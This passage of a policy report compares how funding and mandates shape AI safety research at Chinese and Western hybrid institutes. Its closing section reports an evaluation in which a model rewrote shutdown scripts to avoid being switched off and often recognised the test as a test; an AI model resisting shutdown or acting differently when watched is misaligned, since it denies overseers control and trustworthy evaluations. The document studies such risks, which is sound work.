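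Its safety research is thin by comparison. In a 2023 paper, its researchers made model watermarks harder to remove. These watermarks are hidden patterns that let a developer prove that someone has copied its model. They could help trace a stolen model that criminals were using, but their most obvious purpose is to protect intellectual property. Gao has written about keeping humans in control of AI, but his concern has not visibly led to a research programme at the laboratory he runs.

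The laboratory also has less to gain abroad from doing safety research. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged it a less suitable international partner because of its close links to the Chinese military, and a good study of deceptive models would do little to change that. The military links also make the public record less reliable, since the laboratory could be doing safety or security work that it doesn't publish.

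Zhejiang Lab focuses on what it calls intelligent computing. The survey's chapter on state-backed research institutions covers BAAI, Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Laboratory but not Zhejiang Lab, which suggests that Zhejiang's safety work was small or hard to find in 2024. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, has directed the lab since July 2023. Alibaba Cloud now sells content filters, but there is no sign that Wang has brought similar work to the lab.

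In 2024 Wang signed a declaration calling for global cooperation on AI safety risks, and in February 2026 the United Nations appointed him to its 40-member scientific panel on AI. He has argued that AI development should be discussed within a framework of risk. *AI Safety in China #26* describes him as oriented more toward applications and capacity-building. He sits on the panel as an individual, so his work there doesn't count as research by the laboratory.

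### Why four institutes cannot settle the question

None of the four institutes publishes a full list of customers, so the main users in the table are inferred from what each one provides and who pays for it.

| Institute | Mandate | Main users | Known safety output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | AI research and large models | Researchers and developers | Content tests, a security platform, conferences and dialogues |
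| Beijing-AISI | AI safety and governance | City government, and companies that need testing | A broad benchmark, jailbreak research, governance reports |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Computing infrastructure and advanced research | Organisations that train models | A few papers, including one on watermarks |
| Zhejiang Lab | Intelligent computing | Unclear; the province is its main backer | None known |

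An institute's mandate may influence how much it publishes on severe risks. The institute founded for safety has published the most, and the two that concentrate on computing have published the least. But Shanghai AI Laboratory has run more demanding experiments than Beijing-AISI without a safety mandate, so this research evidently doesn't require one.

Besides having a different mandate from BAAI, Beijing-AISI is six years younger, answers to a different city bureau and has a dean, Yi Zeng, who was already worried about extinction. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as the founder of a Center for Long-term AI and the director of a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of keeping systems far more capable than people in line with human wishes. The Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, leads that laboratory, according to the Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory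 of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The benchmark paper has 21 authors, of whom 20 name Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, but 18 also name the Institute of Automation's BrainCog Lab. Much the same group could have written a similar paper without the city's safety institute.

The mandate could still have mattered by giving Zeng a new source of money. The best check would be to compare his group's publications before and after September 2024. A sharp increase in work on severe risks would suggest that the mandate had an effect, but interest in the subject was rising everywhere in those years, so the check would also need to include a similar group without a new institute.

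With so few cases, coincidences are also common. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with safety, such as whether an institute's director studied abroad, and each of the four institutes has an even chance of having it. In two of the 16 possible combinations, Beijing-AISI is either the only institute with the trait or the only one without it. The trait therefore has a one in eight chance of seeming to explain the difference perfectly. With ten independent traits of this kind, the chance that at least one would seem to do so is about 74 percent.

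The comparison provides even less evidence about the effect of the hybrid form. All four institutes have government backing and work with companies or universities, so these shared features cannot explain why their safety research differs. Isolating the effect of the hybrid form would require comparing them with ministry laboratories, university groups and company teams of similar size and skill. The comparison would also need to include ordinary hybrid institutes, such as the hundreds in Guangdong that advise factories and that no one has asked about loss of control.

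## Comparable public-private institutes in other countries

The Chinese institutes all work under one political system, so comparing them with each other cannot separate the effect of the hybrid form from the effect of Chinese policy. Institutes in France, Germany, Britain, Canada and Singapore allow a rough check because they also combine public and private sponsors, but no regulator in those countries makes chatbot providers test for political content. If contracts and performance reviews push researchers toward work that is easy to sell and measure, they should do so in these countries too, though the subjects will differ.

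### France: companies bring the problems

Confiance.ai (*confiance* means trust) was a French programme to make AI reliable enough for industry. It began in 2021 and was planned to last four years, with a budget of €45 million. Thirteen companies and research organisations formed its core, and it eventually had nearly fifty partners. CEA-List, a French public laboratory, describes it as a cornerstone of the national AI strategy and says France 2030, the state's investment plan, funded it. How much the companies added is unconfirmed.

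IRT SystemX, which led the programme, is a hybrid institute where company engineers and public researchers work on shared projects. The state chose the broad subject by making trustworthy AI one of its "grand challenges", a set of public investment programmes for disruptive technology. Companies then influenced the details, because researchers tested their methods on industrial problems.

A participating company gets a procedure for specifying, designing, assessing and operating an AI system, along with a catalogue of software tools. IRT SystemX emphasises robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means having a system report how reliable each output is likely to be. For example, a manufacturer might want a camera to find cracks in engine parts. Its engineers would first define which cracks matter, then test the camera in poor light, have it pass doubtful parts to a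 human inspector, and keep checking its error rate after installation. If the EU's AI Act applied to the camera, the records from these steps would also help the manufacturer show compliance.

Complying with the Act is now an explicit reason for companies to join SystemX's projects. The next one, called Trust in AI Systems or CSIA, will last 48 months. Its six industrial partners include the shipbuilder Naval Group, the engine maker Safran and the defence company Thales, according to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI*. The project's head, Sana Tmar, says in a press release that companies join to get a method and tools that comply with European regulation (IRT SystemX, 2026). This is more direct evidence of customers' motives than any available for the Chinese institutes, although SystemX has an interest in attracting customers.

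Compliance explains only part of the programme. Confiance.ai started about three years before the Act entered into force, and a manufacturer wants its crack detector to work whether or not a law requires it. SystemX also helps to shape the rules. Its *Chapitre IA de confiance* (2025) credits the institute with a key role in developing European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components. Shanghai AI Laboratory similarly combines research with standards work, since its director chairs a national standards group.

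To keep the results in use, SystemX and several large companies founded the European Trustworthy AI Association. According to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, the association offers the method and open-source tools to industry and is open to companies, regulators and certification bodies. Firms that did not fund the research can therefore use much of it.

Little of this work concerns severe risks. None of the six companies in the new project is known for training the most capable models. They mostly put AI into products and services, so they need to know whether a component will fail. The new project extends the research to generative AI, through about ten industrial use cases, and SystemX also plans work on cybersecurity. Researchers could learn something about controlling more capable agents from a study of whether an attacker can trick a factory's AI assistant, but the companies would be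 funding it to make the factory safer.

### Germany: assessment as a service

German companies can buy an assessment without joining a consortium. One seller is Fraunhofer IAIS, the Fraunhofer Society's institute for intelligent analysis and information systems, near Bonn. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* includes:

- help with implementing the AI Act
- technical safeguards for a customer's AI system
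- test requirements written for the customer's field
- an assessment of the system, with a scientific evaluation report
- automated testing that the customer can build into its own operations

Fraunhofer IAIS also publishes a free guide for assessors, the *AI Assessment Catalog*, which explains that official guidelines for trustworthy AI were often too abstract for developers to apply. A guideline may call only for fairness, but someone assessing software that ranks job applicants has to decide which groups to compare, how large a difference is acceptable and what evidence the developer must supply. The catalogue helps assessors turn general aims into criteria for a particular application, whereas the Chinese filing standard sets the same minimum question counts and pass marks for every chatbot.

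Because the catalogue is free, outsiders can try it without hiring Fraunhofer. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, used it to try to certify a publicly available AI system. They were interested in systems that were not designed for certification and may no longer have active developers. Such systems are hard to assess with any catalogue because there may be nobody to ask how they work. Companies assessing them have a reason to pay for expert help despite the free catalogue.

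The AI Act has clearly influenced what Fraunhofer sells. The Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, which include many uses in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure. While it was still a draft, two other Fraunhofer institutes interviewed experts and found that a lack of guidelines left companies uncertain, according to *KI certification and security from the perspective of companies*. In August 2024, the month the Act entered into force, Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024), whose title presents the Act as an opportunity, announced a service to prepare businesses for it.

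Six months later the institute had a department for the subject. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025) describes the department as helping organisations use AI in line with the Act and develop new business models for testing it. *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, from its sister institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers the period after the first assessment. It describes a procedure that turns legal requirements into measurable criteria, which a company or outside auditor can monitor for as long as the system is in use. This could bring in money every year, rather than the single fee from a one-off certificate.

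Fraunhofer's funding rule adds to the incentive, because income from industry also raises an institute's share of base funding. The Act's effect on the research itself is less certain. Fraunhofer had published the catalogue while the Act was still a bill, and had planned a test catalogue with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, as Computer & Automation's *A test catalog for the certification of AI* reported. The agency's interest in certification may have mattered as much as private demand.

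European compliance work could include testing for severe risks. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the EU's 2025 code of practice for those developers says include loss of control and help with weapons. China's generative AI standard omits both. An institute in Paris or Bonn could sell tests for these risks, but it would have few local customers. France has Mistral, but most companies near either institute use AI trained by others. The same law can create demand for research on severe risks and for more routine compliance research, and an institute will tend to do the kind its customers need.

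### Britain's national institute turns to defence

The Alan Turing Institute in London receives little of its income from companies, and it was the government that changed its agenda. A state research council and five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it as a charity in 2015 to work on data science, and it added AI two years later.

The Alan Turing Institute's income was £49.0 million in the year to March 2025. Government grants and contracts made up about 76 percent of it. The institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists £1 million from the drugmaker Roche and £600,000 from the consultancy Accenture, together about 3 percent of the total. The table uses figures from the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*.

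| Year to March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Contracts as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.3m | £19.0m | £2.9m | 8% |
| 2022 | £51.1m | £35.0m | £2.7m | 5% |
| 2023 | £52.5m | £32.1m | £5.6m | 11% |
| 2024 | £45.0m | £21.9m | £9.0m | 20% |
| 2025 | £49.0m | £24.2m | £12.9m | 26% |

The institute's income from government contracts more than quadrupled in four years. Much of it probably came from defence and security customers, since the subsidiary that handles their work earned £14.4 million in the final year. The institute was therefore moving toward defence before any minister publicly told it to.

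The institute had also begun to cut its research. After an independent review in 2023, and in line with conditions from the research council, it examined more than 100 projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. It wanted fewer projects with a larger effect, and its chief executive at the time, Jean Innes, wrote that the decisions were no reflection on the quality of the work.

In July 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute asking it to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. He also suggested new leadership. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*), but further government investment would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter (BBC, *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*).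 Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw funding (Times Higher Education, 2025, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*).

The institute agreed on 15 August. It set up a working group with government officials and promised more work on defence. It would continue health and environmental research where this suited the government's aims and the interests of philanthropic and private funders, according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty AI*. Innes resigned twelve days later. The minister's letter may not have been the main reason, since 93 employees had signed a letter at the end of 2024 saying they lacked confidence in the leadership.

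Kyle had no vote on the board. Each founder is entitled to one trustee, but since 2024 the board has chosen that trustee from the founder's nominees. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' trustees, and an independent chair has the casting vote. In principle, these rules protect the institute well against any single sponsor, but they could not replace the government's money. The charity's legal purpose also gave little protection, because "data sciences" is broad enough to cover both cyber defence and the ethics of AI.

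The institute's research council had awarded it £100 million in base funding over five years, starting at £18 million a year. The council is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* gave health, the environment, and defence and security as examples of what the money was for. Base funding should free an institute from chasing customers, but the Turing's experience suggests that it offers much less protection against the funder, especially when the grant includes a review halfway through.

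That review, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, went further than Kyle's letter. It found evidence of scientific excellence but called the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", and UKRI wanted a plan by September 2026. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

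By then the institute had a new head, George Williamson, who argued in October that Britain needed its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut off theirs (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The Turing had already done some related work. In spring 2025 the government commissioned it to find out how small a language model could be and still reason well about a complex task. After six weeks its researchers had a model for health questions that could run on a laptop.

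Some of the institute's security research addresses severe harm. One mission aims to protect power grids, water supplies and transport from cyberattacks. Its researchers are developing a tool called Smoke and Mirrors, which imitates an industrial control system to reveal what malware inside it is designed to do. Other researchers are writing benchmarks for AI systems that defend infrastructure. The institute also helped found the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, companies and universities. Security agencies and infrastructure operators are the main users of this work, so little of it is compliance work. Only part of it is frontier risk research, since the attackers may not be using advanced AI.

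Ethics has a smaller place in the Alan Turing Institute's new programme. The BBC reported that the institute had lately focused more on responsible AI, including a recent study of romance scammers. The new programme's main areas are defence, the environment and health. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Horton, 2025) describes it as a major strategic shift. Research on digital society and policy remains as a "demand-led" service, so its researchers will spend more time answering other people's questions. An employee quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* called a single focus "too narrow". The government replied that the institute relied heavily on public funding.

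### Canada and Singapore: several sponsors, separate tasks

Canada's two best-known AI institutes began as places for research and training. The Vector Institute opened in Toronto in 2017 with support from the federal government, Ontario and many companies. Mila, in Montreal, grew out of Yoshua Bengio's university research group and also works with companies. Both receive federal money through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that manages much of the national AI strategy. The private share of each institute's current budget is unconfirmed.

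As part of its safety work, Vector helped build Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests for the British AI safety institute's software, which Shanghai AI Laboratory used in its own study of frontier risks. The collection covers ordinary abilities such as mathematics as well as dangerous ones, so it suits both companies comparing products and researchers worried about catastrophe.

When Canada founded its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, it split the research between two organisations. CIFAR runs a programme in which scientists propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that reflect the government's priorities. An official who needs a test by next spring can therefore ask the council without taking staff away from university scientists studying more distant problems.

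Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 article gives a reason to expect this to work. They argue that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong incentives for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second. But CIFAR's grants still have to compete for public money, and scientists who choose their own topics may choose bias or privacy over loss of control.

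In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that began at Mila and is funded by philanthropy. It aims to develop AI that can help people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own, and its founders wanted to insulate this work from commercial and government pressure. Mila had given Bengio decades of academic freedom, so his decision is a sign that even a sympathetic institute may not be the best place for this research. He may also have simply needed more money and engineers than a university group could attract.

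Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives companies a more formal role. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both promotes and regulates digital industries, set up the non-profit in June 2023. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean company Aicadium joined the authority as "premier members", which help set the foundation's direction. Dozens of other companies joined as ordinary members. How the authority and the companies divide the costs is unconfirmed.

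The foundation's first product was software for testing AI systems against principles such as fairness, transparency and robustness. A company runs the tests itself and receives a report that it can show to customers. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing applications built on language models, including by trying to provoke harmful answers. Companies use these tools voluntarily and do not receive a government safety certificate for doing so. A bank might still run the tests to find out whether its new chatbot could damage its reputation.

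A compliance market would produce much the same product, but no law requires this one. The foundation's members sell or use AI and benefit from a common test that customers in several countries accept. Singapore does more of its work on advanced AI outside the foundation. Its designated AI safety institute is at Nanyang Technological University, and the government also supports the international report on safety research priorities to which Zhou Bowen and Bengio contribute.

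### Money reserved for severe risks

Britain has also organised joint funding for research on severe risks. In July 2025, its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. The backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing power from Amazon. The project supports work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on ways to control systems that may not be aligned.

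The AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government body, and the Alignment Project is a fund rather than a laboratory. The project still shows that a government, companies and charities can jointly pay for research that has no immediate customer, even when one of the companies builds the systems under study.

The Turing's accounts illustrate how the terms of a grant can protect a research subject. British charities separate *restricted* funds, which they may use only for the purpose the donor specified, from *unrestricted* funds, which their trustees control. The Gates Foundation's money at the Turing was restricted to research on the security and privacy of national identity systems, so the trustees could not move it to cyber defence when the institute changed direction.

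The Turing's money for AI safety came with weaker terms. In 2019 DeepMind and the Aphorism Foundation each gave £1 million to support its work on safe and ethical AI. Both gifts were legally unrestricted, so the trustees could in principle have chosen another use for them, but they kept the money in a separate fund. In the year to March 2025 the institute spent £121,008 from this fund, less than it spent on an average day, and £637,000 was left. The institute may also have paid for safety research from other budgets, but it did not spend these gifts quickly, even though the donors had said what they were for.

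The Alignment Project decides what subject its money will fund before any institute receives it. The AI Security Institute publishes a list of research problems, and applicants have to propose a project that addresses them. For example, a university that won a grant to study deceptive models could not use it to build a content filter. Because a public body runs the competition, the companies backing it also have less control than they would if each commissioned its own study. It is unconfirmed whether any backer can veto a project.

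A project grant can still free an institute's own money for compliance work, as in the earlier worked example. This risk is lower when the recipient is a mathematician or computer scientist who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and recruiting such people is one of the project's aims. The protection also ends with the grant, after which the researcher needs another sponsor.

The fund depends on the same government that redirected the Turing. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, they said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British government has therefore fairly consistently favoured security over ethics at both institutes, and at the AI Security Institute this has helped research on the most severe risks.

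In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, the UK government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the Turing's five-year core grant. Another £100 million will establish a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

The new laboratory could become a stronger example of joint funding than the Alignment Project. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide it with up to £200 million in "resources". If this is right and the companies provide the full amount, they will account for two-thirds of the initial support. "Resources" probably include computing power or access to models, which a company can value at its own list prices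 and may find easier to withdraw than cash. The laboratory would also be in an awkward position if it relied on Anthropic's models and found that they helped people make weapons. Its independence will depend heavily on who appoints its director and who decides what it can publish.

### How the cases compare

In these cases, the agenda follows the sponsor or customer with the most influence over the next budget. French and German manufacturers want reliable products that meet the law, and the British government wants security. The Turing's experience shows that a sponsor can pull a hybrid institute toward defence rather than compliance work.

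All of these institutes are known for the pattern they illustrate, which weakens the comparison. A random sample of European institutes would probably include many whose sponsors barely influence their research. The institutes' publicity also covers the work they sell more than low-profile research supported by base funding.

An institute's mix of research can also differ greatly from its country's. Britain and Singapore have given much of their work on severe risks to specialised bodies, so the Alan Turing Institute or the AI Verify Foundation can choose not to study those risks without the country neglecting them. China's national safety association had no research staff as of 2025. If Shanghai AI Laboratory stopped testing for self-replication, it would be less certain that another Chinese institute would take over the work.

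| Case | Main sponsors | Known funding | Who sets the programme | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiance.ai and CSIA, France | State, companies and public laboratories | €45 million for Confiance.ai; public and private shares unconfirmed | The state chose the theme; companies supply problems | Methods and tools for reliable industrial AI |
| Fraunhofer IAIS, Germany | Federal and state governments, companies | Across Fraunhofer, roughly a third each from base funding, companies and competitive public projects | The institute and its customers | Assessments, a free catalogue and help with the AI Act |
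| Alan Turing Institute, Britain | Research council and five universities | £49.0 million in 2024–25, about 76 percent from government | The board, under pressure from the government | Cyber defence and AI security; a small fund for safe and ethical AI |
| Vector Institute and Mila, Canada | Governments, universities and companies | Current shares unconfirmed | The institutes and their researchers | Evaluation tools and academic research |
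| CIFAR's safety programme, Canada | Federal government | Part of C$50 million over five years | Scientists propose projects | Grants for independent research |
| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Government authority and technology companies | Shares unconfirmed | The authority and premier members | Voluntary testing tools |
| Alignment Project, Britain | Governments, charities and companies | £15 million at launch | AI Security Institute | Grants for research on alignment and control |
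| AI Biosecurity Lab, Britain (planned) | Government, OpenAI and Anthropic | £100 million in public money, plus reported company resources of up to £200 million | Unconfirmed | None yet |

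## Measuring the balance between compliance and frontier risk work

The Alan Turing Institute's accounts at least show how much it spent in a year from its fund for safe and ethical AI. None of the Chinese institutes is known to publish a similar figure, so most people who want to know how much of their safety research is compliance work count papers, which are public and include dates and names.

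### What can be counted

An institute's papers cover the science it chooses to publish but few of the services it sells, because a company that pays for a test of its chatbot seldom wants the failures in a journal.

A hypothetical institute has 20 researchers. Fifteen of them test customers' chatbots and write confidential reports. The other five study deceptive models and publish ten papers a year. Their experiments use 70 percent of the institute's computing time and bring in no contracts.

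| Measure | Share that is frontier risk research |
|---|---|
| Papers | 100% |
| Computing time | 70% |
| Staff | 25% |
| Contract income | 0% |

All four figures are correct, and the institute's press office and its critics could each cite the one that supports their view. Staff time probably comes closest to what people mean by a research agenda, since a researcher can't test a chatbot and study deception at the same time.

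Staff time is hard to observe from outside. Most contributors to Beijing-AISI's benchmark also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a headcount could credit them to either institution or to both. Grant records list titles and amounts but leave out base funding, and the word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in a title could refer to many kinds of work. Products often serve both compliance and frontier risk work. Shanghai AI Laboratory's free toolkit, for example, tests for deception as well as for prohibited content. Institutes rarely disclose computing time, and a measure based on it would give more weight to experiments on large models than to theory, which may need only a laptop.

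### Concordia AI's paper counts

The most widely used counts of Chinese safety research come from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. By April 2026 the count had reached 57. That figure covers a single month, but it is consistent with The Cognitive Revolution's estimate of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

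Output has therefore grown nearly tenfold in under three years. This growth is only weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the counts are not compared with the total number of AI papers. If Chinese researchers' total output of AI papers had grown by the same factor, safety's share would not have changed.

The 2024 report included only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied a frontier model, meaning a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. "Frontier" here describes the model, not the harm. The papers Concordia AI highlighted include FLAMES (the Shanghai test of values such as harmony) and work on watermarks for language models, neither of which is mainly about severe risks.

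The same rule excludes many relevant studies of smaller models, and Concordia AI cites this as one reason it found so little work on interpretability. The rule also leaves out work on protecting data and model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Much compliance work would be excluded for similar reasons, and nobody is known to count it separately. Compliance work could therefore have grown faster, slower or not at all while the count rose from 15 papers to 57.

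Concordia AI identified the leading groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior people who guided the research. A group qualified if one of its members had been listed in one of those positions on at least three papers. Although monthly output had more than doubled, the number of groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, mostly because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria. An institute that spends two years on a single difficult experiment fails this test, which a professor with a dozen productive students passes easily.

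Most of the 11 groups were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. The others included ByteDance, Microsoft Research Asia and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Universities also make up most of the longer 2026 list, but Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes.

One in ten is a lot for a single laboratory, but counting co-authored papers overstates the contribution of institutions that collaborate widely. A paper with nine university authors and one from the laboratory counts as much as a paper the laboratory wrote alone. About six in ten AI papers involve more than one institution, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026).

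Concordia AI can also count tests instead of papers. Its review of 2024 mentions a database of more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutions that had published frontier safety benchmarks or evaluations. These counts are more useful for studying hybrid institutes than a monthly total of papers, although they don't show who runs the tests.

Concordia AI works with several of the organisations it describes, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, Z.AI and TC260. DeepSeek also commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI therefore gains if Chinese safety research looks serious and growing. However, it published the list of papers behind its 2024 report, so a sceptic can reclassify them by a different rule.

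### How classification decides the answer

Reclassifying an institute's papers could substantially change the measured balance between compliance and frontier risk work. Suppose an institute has published 100 safety papers, of which 50 are only about compliance, 20 are only about frontier risks and 30 are about both. Compliance work would make up 80% of the total if the 30 mixed papers were counted as compliance, but 50% if they were counted as frontier risk work.

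| Treatment of the 30 papers on both | Compliance | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as compliance | 80 | 20 |
| Count half of each paper on either side | 65 | 35 |
| Count them as frontier risk | 50 | 50 |

The institute looks four times as interested in compliance as in severe risks if the 30 overlapping papers count as compliance, and equally interested in both if they count as frontier risk. The choice can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a university group has 35 papers on frontier risks, 65 on other safety subjects and none that overlap. Its frontier share is 35 percent under every rule. The institute's share is 20 percent under the first rule, which puts it behind the university group, and 50 percent under the second, which puts it ahead.

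Hybrid institutes probably publish more of these ambiguous papers than universities do, because they have both industrial customers and scientific ambitions. A biased rule for classifying the papers would therefore probably affect the institutes' results more. The safest practice is to report the overlap as its own category and give the range, here 20 to 50 percent, instead of a single number.

The DeepSeek assessment would be hard to classify as either compliance or frontier risk work. It covers frontier risks, testing for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, for manipulation, and for loss of control. But "systemic risk" is also the EU AI Act's term, and in 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. If DeepSeek wanted the report partly to satisfy European regulators, which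 is unconfirmed, it is also compliance work. In either case, DeepSeek paid for tests that Chinese rules do not require, so contract income can support research on severe risks when a customer is willing to pay for it.

Classification errors are a further problem in large collections of papers, which people increasingly sort with language models. Suppose that 50 papers in a set of 1,000 concern severe risks. A classifier that correctly flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag about 93 papers, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of them will be mistakes. Measuring a rare subject therefore requires either a very accurate classifier or a manual check of each positive result.

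### Companies and universities

The best available comparison of company and university research, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), leaves out hybrid institutes but helps test the idea that commercial money pulls researchers toward compliance. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five American technology companies or their laboratories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used one of OpenAI's models to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects.

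One study divided the credit for each paper according to its authors' affiliations. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper. This method handles papers with only one co-author from an institution better than Concordia AI's one-in-ten rule does.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers, after dividing credit | 1,527 | 3,578 |
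| Share on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share on high-risk uses and behaviour | 4% | 6% |
| Papers on misinformation | 8 | 53 |

The last two rows come from a keyword search for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Universities wrote more safety papers because they wrote more papers of every kind, but companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety. The companies' most influential work was on alignment and testing models, while universities dominated research on ethics and bias.

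This is nearly the opposite of what the multitask model would predict. Companies with products to sell published proportionally more on the general behaviour of models and less on the harms that already appear in customer complaints and court cases. Strauss and colleagues suggest this is because companies are reluctant to publicise evidence that could help someone sue them, and because ideas about existential risk have influenced what the laboratories study. They regard the outcome as a failure because they want more research on products in use.

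The first reason suggests that the numbers understate compliance work. Companies surely test their products for legal and commercial problems, but they keep many of the results private. The study also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests. Compliance work could easily be the larger part of what these companies do and still barely appear in their papers.

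Alignment is also not the same as frontier risk research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment, but it also makes the chatbot worth paying for. Even the simpler distinction between research on products before and after release proved difficult to draw. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and estimated that between 15 and 35 percent dealt substantively with systems in use, but both models left many papers unclassified.

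The study also omits independent non-profits, where nearly all of the Western safety field began, according to The Cognitive Revolution. China has hardly any such organisations, and its universities do comparable work. Comparing Chinese and American universities would therefore make the Chinese ones look unusually interested in severe risks, because the American research was done outside universities.

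Caixin reports that universities and public research institutes form the backbone of Chinese AI research as a whole, while leading companies and "new-type laboratories" have concentrated influence. These laboratories may not be the same as the science ministry's category of new-type research institutions. Still, Concordia AI's list has a similar pattern, with many university groups and one very productive laboratory in Shanghai, so safety research may just be distributed the way AI research is.

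### Whether the research reaches deployed models

A paper on deceptive models protects people only if developers use it, and developers disclose little that would show whether they do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies made no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though they may have run tests in private.

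The share of safety evaluations published also depends on whether one counts companies or releases. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's episode on China, five of ten companies publish them. That figure and the figure of under 4 percent of releases can both be correct if a company publishes evaluations for its flagship but not for dozens of smaller models.

Concordia AI tries to get around the silence by testing models itself. Its monitoring platform scores 47 models from China and elsewhere on dangerous capabilities and on safety, and combines the scores into a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises an early round of results, reports that the highest index recorded so far had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. This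 measure can't fall, and a single model with a higher index would raise it even if every other developer had improved. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell in some areas.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One would expect this if developers mostly fix what regulators and customers check. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a pathogen much as it trains the model to refuse banned political questions, but a list of forbidden requests won't make an agent accept being switched off. However, Concordia's platform also covers American models, so Chinese institutes or rules can't be the whole explanation, and loss of control may simply be a harder problem than misuse.

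By August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests or scoring could explain part of the increase.

DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings of Concordia AI's assessment, and the two sides agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was less capable of causing serious harm than the best models, open or closed, in all five areas, and much safer than its predecessor. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Attacks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain for biological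 risks.

The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model would behave in real use, because it often recognised the shutdown test as a test. It may have behaved better than it otherwise would, or played along with what looked like a story about a rebellious machine.

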